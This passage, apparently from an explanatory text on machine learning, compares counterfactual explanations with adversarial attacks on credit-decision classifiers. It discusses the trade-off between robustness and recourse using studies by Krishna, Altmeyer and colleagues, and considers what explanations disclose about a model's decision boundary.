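C-CHVAE is an explanation method and NAE is an attack, but both keep their results realistic by searching among the inputs that a generative model can produce. If they use the same generative model and no features are protected, they solve the same problem. The table shows that a method's results depend more on how it searches than on whether its designers wanted explanations or attacks. For example, an explanation from C-CHVAE is much more like an attack by NAE than like an explanation from Wachter and colleagues' method.

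The experiment made agreement more likely by letting the explanation methods change every feature, including ones a person can't change. MACE accepts constraints, such as a fixed age, and an explanation that satisfies them can differ greatly from an unconstrained attack.

Some researchers now combine adversarial attacks with counterfactual explanations. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains the decisions of graph neural networks, which classify items connected in a network. It builds a counterfactual by removing existing connections and adding new ones, using an attack to find additions that would have a large effect.

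### Robustness makes a different decision harder to reach

If the nearest adversarial change is also the nearest counterfactual, a defence that increases the distance to it also increases how much a person must change to get a different decision. For example, if a verifier proves that a loan model is robust at radius r around a refused applicant, no change of size r or less would get that applicant the loan. The bank can present this result as protection against manipulation, while the applicant can read it as a lower bound on how much they would have to change.

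Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, tested the effect on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks with adversarial training at radii from 0 to 0.3, then ran several methods for finding counterfactuals. The counterfactuals were always farther from the original inputs for the adversarially trained models, and the difference grew with the training radius. The evidence for this direction is experimental, because their theorems limit the size of the difference but don't prove which model's counterfactuals are farther away.

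They also report that the share of people for whom the methods found a valid counterfactual fell to zero on average at training radii above 0.2. The methods may have missed counterfactuals that existed, because their search budget was limited and more distant counterfactuals are harder to find. A complete verifier could have distinguished a failed search from a decision that the applicant couldn't change.

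The trade-off isn't inevitable, because ε* covers changes to every feature, while an applicant's cost depends only on the features they can change. Suppose a bank grants a loan when x1 + x2 ≥ 1, where x1 measures salary and x2 the number of pets, both in suitable units. For an applicant at (0, 0), the L∞ distance is 0.5, and a raise alone would have to be 1. The bank could double the distance in two ways:

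- With the rule x1/2 + x2/2 ≥ 1, the distance is 1 and the required raise is 2.
- With the rule x1 ≥ 1, the distance is 1 and the required raise is still 1.

The second rule blocks the invented pets without requiring more of an honest applicant, whereas the first makes it harder for honest applicants too. Average distance can't distinguish between the two rules, so part of the increase that Krishna and colleagues found may have come from closing loopholes.

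Altmeyer and colleagues designed a training method to achieve something like the second rule. The method generates counterfactuals during training and pushes the model to make them resemble real cases with the desired label. It also trains the model on the small intermediate changes as adversarial examples, and can protect features that people can't change, so that the model relies on them less. They prove that for linear classifiers, under assumptions about the data, protecting a feature makes the model less sensitive to it relative to the others.

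They then compared neural networks with and without this training. The protected features were age in the first four datasets below and the top and bottom rows of pixels in MNIST. The cost is the L1 distance to a valid counterfactual that does not change the protected features.

| Dataset | Change in cost | Sensitivity to protected features, ordinary training | Sensitivity, counterfactual training |
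|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| California housing | −44% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Adult | −4% (not significant) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Credit card default | +18% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | +35% | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Altmeyer and colleagues also report better resistance to attacks on all datasets, so a network can become more robust even as the distance to its counterfactuals falls. It is less clear why the distance fell. It fell most on Give Me Some Credit, where the network became more sensitive to age, and rose on credit card default, where the sensitivity to age disappeared. This is the opposite of what the theory for linear classifiers would suggest. The distances also aren't minimal, because the gradient search used to find the counterfactuals favours ones typical of what the model has learned.

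Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the two increases arose because more plausible counterfactuals require larger changes to the input. Small adversarial changes were enough to fool the ordinary MNIST network, and the resulting images counted as counterfactuals even though nobody would recognise the new digit. Someone who wants an explanation loses nothing useful when these are no longer available.

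A bank could also make its model robust in only one direction. Altmeyer and colleagues describe work by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, who adapt adversarial training to make the favourable decision easier to reach. People who already have that decision can still be far from the boundary. But this training may also help applicants who cheat, unless it applies only to features that the bank can check.

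### What an explanation discloses

Wachter and colleagues list trade secrets and manipulation by applicants among the reasons companies resist explaining their decisions. They recommend counterfactuals partly because each one discloses little. Freiesleben, citing Sokol and Flach, warns that counterfactuals can still disclose enough about a model to help someone attack it.

How much one counterfactual reveals depends on the model and the norm. For a linear classifier, a single nearest counterfactual in L2 reveals the entire boundary, however many features there are, because the boundary passes through the counterfactual at a right angle to the change. An applicant who learns that the nearest change is (−0.6, 0.2) can work out that the weights are in the ratio 3 to −1, and can then predict the decision for anyone.

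The nearest change in L1 for the same classifier is (−0.667, 0). This gives one point on the boundary and shows that no feature weighs more than the first. With two features, a second applicant's explanation would usually be enough to determine the boundary line, but with 50 features it would take about 50 explanations. Explanations that change few features therefore also disclose less about the classifier.

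A neural network's decision boundary bends, so a counterfactual explanation shows only the part near the applicant. In the example network, an applicant needs x1 = 0.6 when x2 is between −0.6 and 0.6, but x1 = 0.2 is enough when x2 = 1. The L2 counterfactual for an applicant at (0, 0) is (0.6, 0), which wrongly suggests that everyone needs x1 = 0.6. A guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest one also implies that every input closer to the applicant is refused.

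Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from a counterfactual explanation. The submitted data isn't enough to tell them apart. An applicant who earns €5,000 more and one who only claims to will send the bank the same numbers, so the bank has to verify the salary.

Leaving unverifiable features out of explanations would make cheating harder, but honest applicants would not learn that the number of their pets had counted against them. Removing such features from the model avoids both problems, if the bank can accept any loss of accuracy. A counterfactual with a safety margin also hides the exact position of the boundary, but an honest applicant who follows it will change more than the decision requires.
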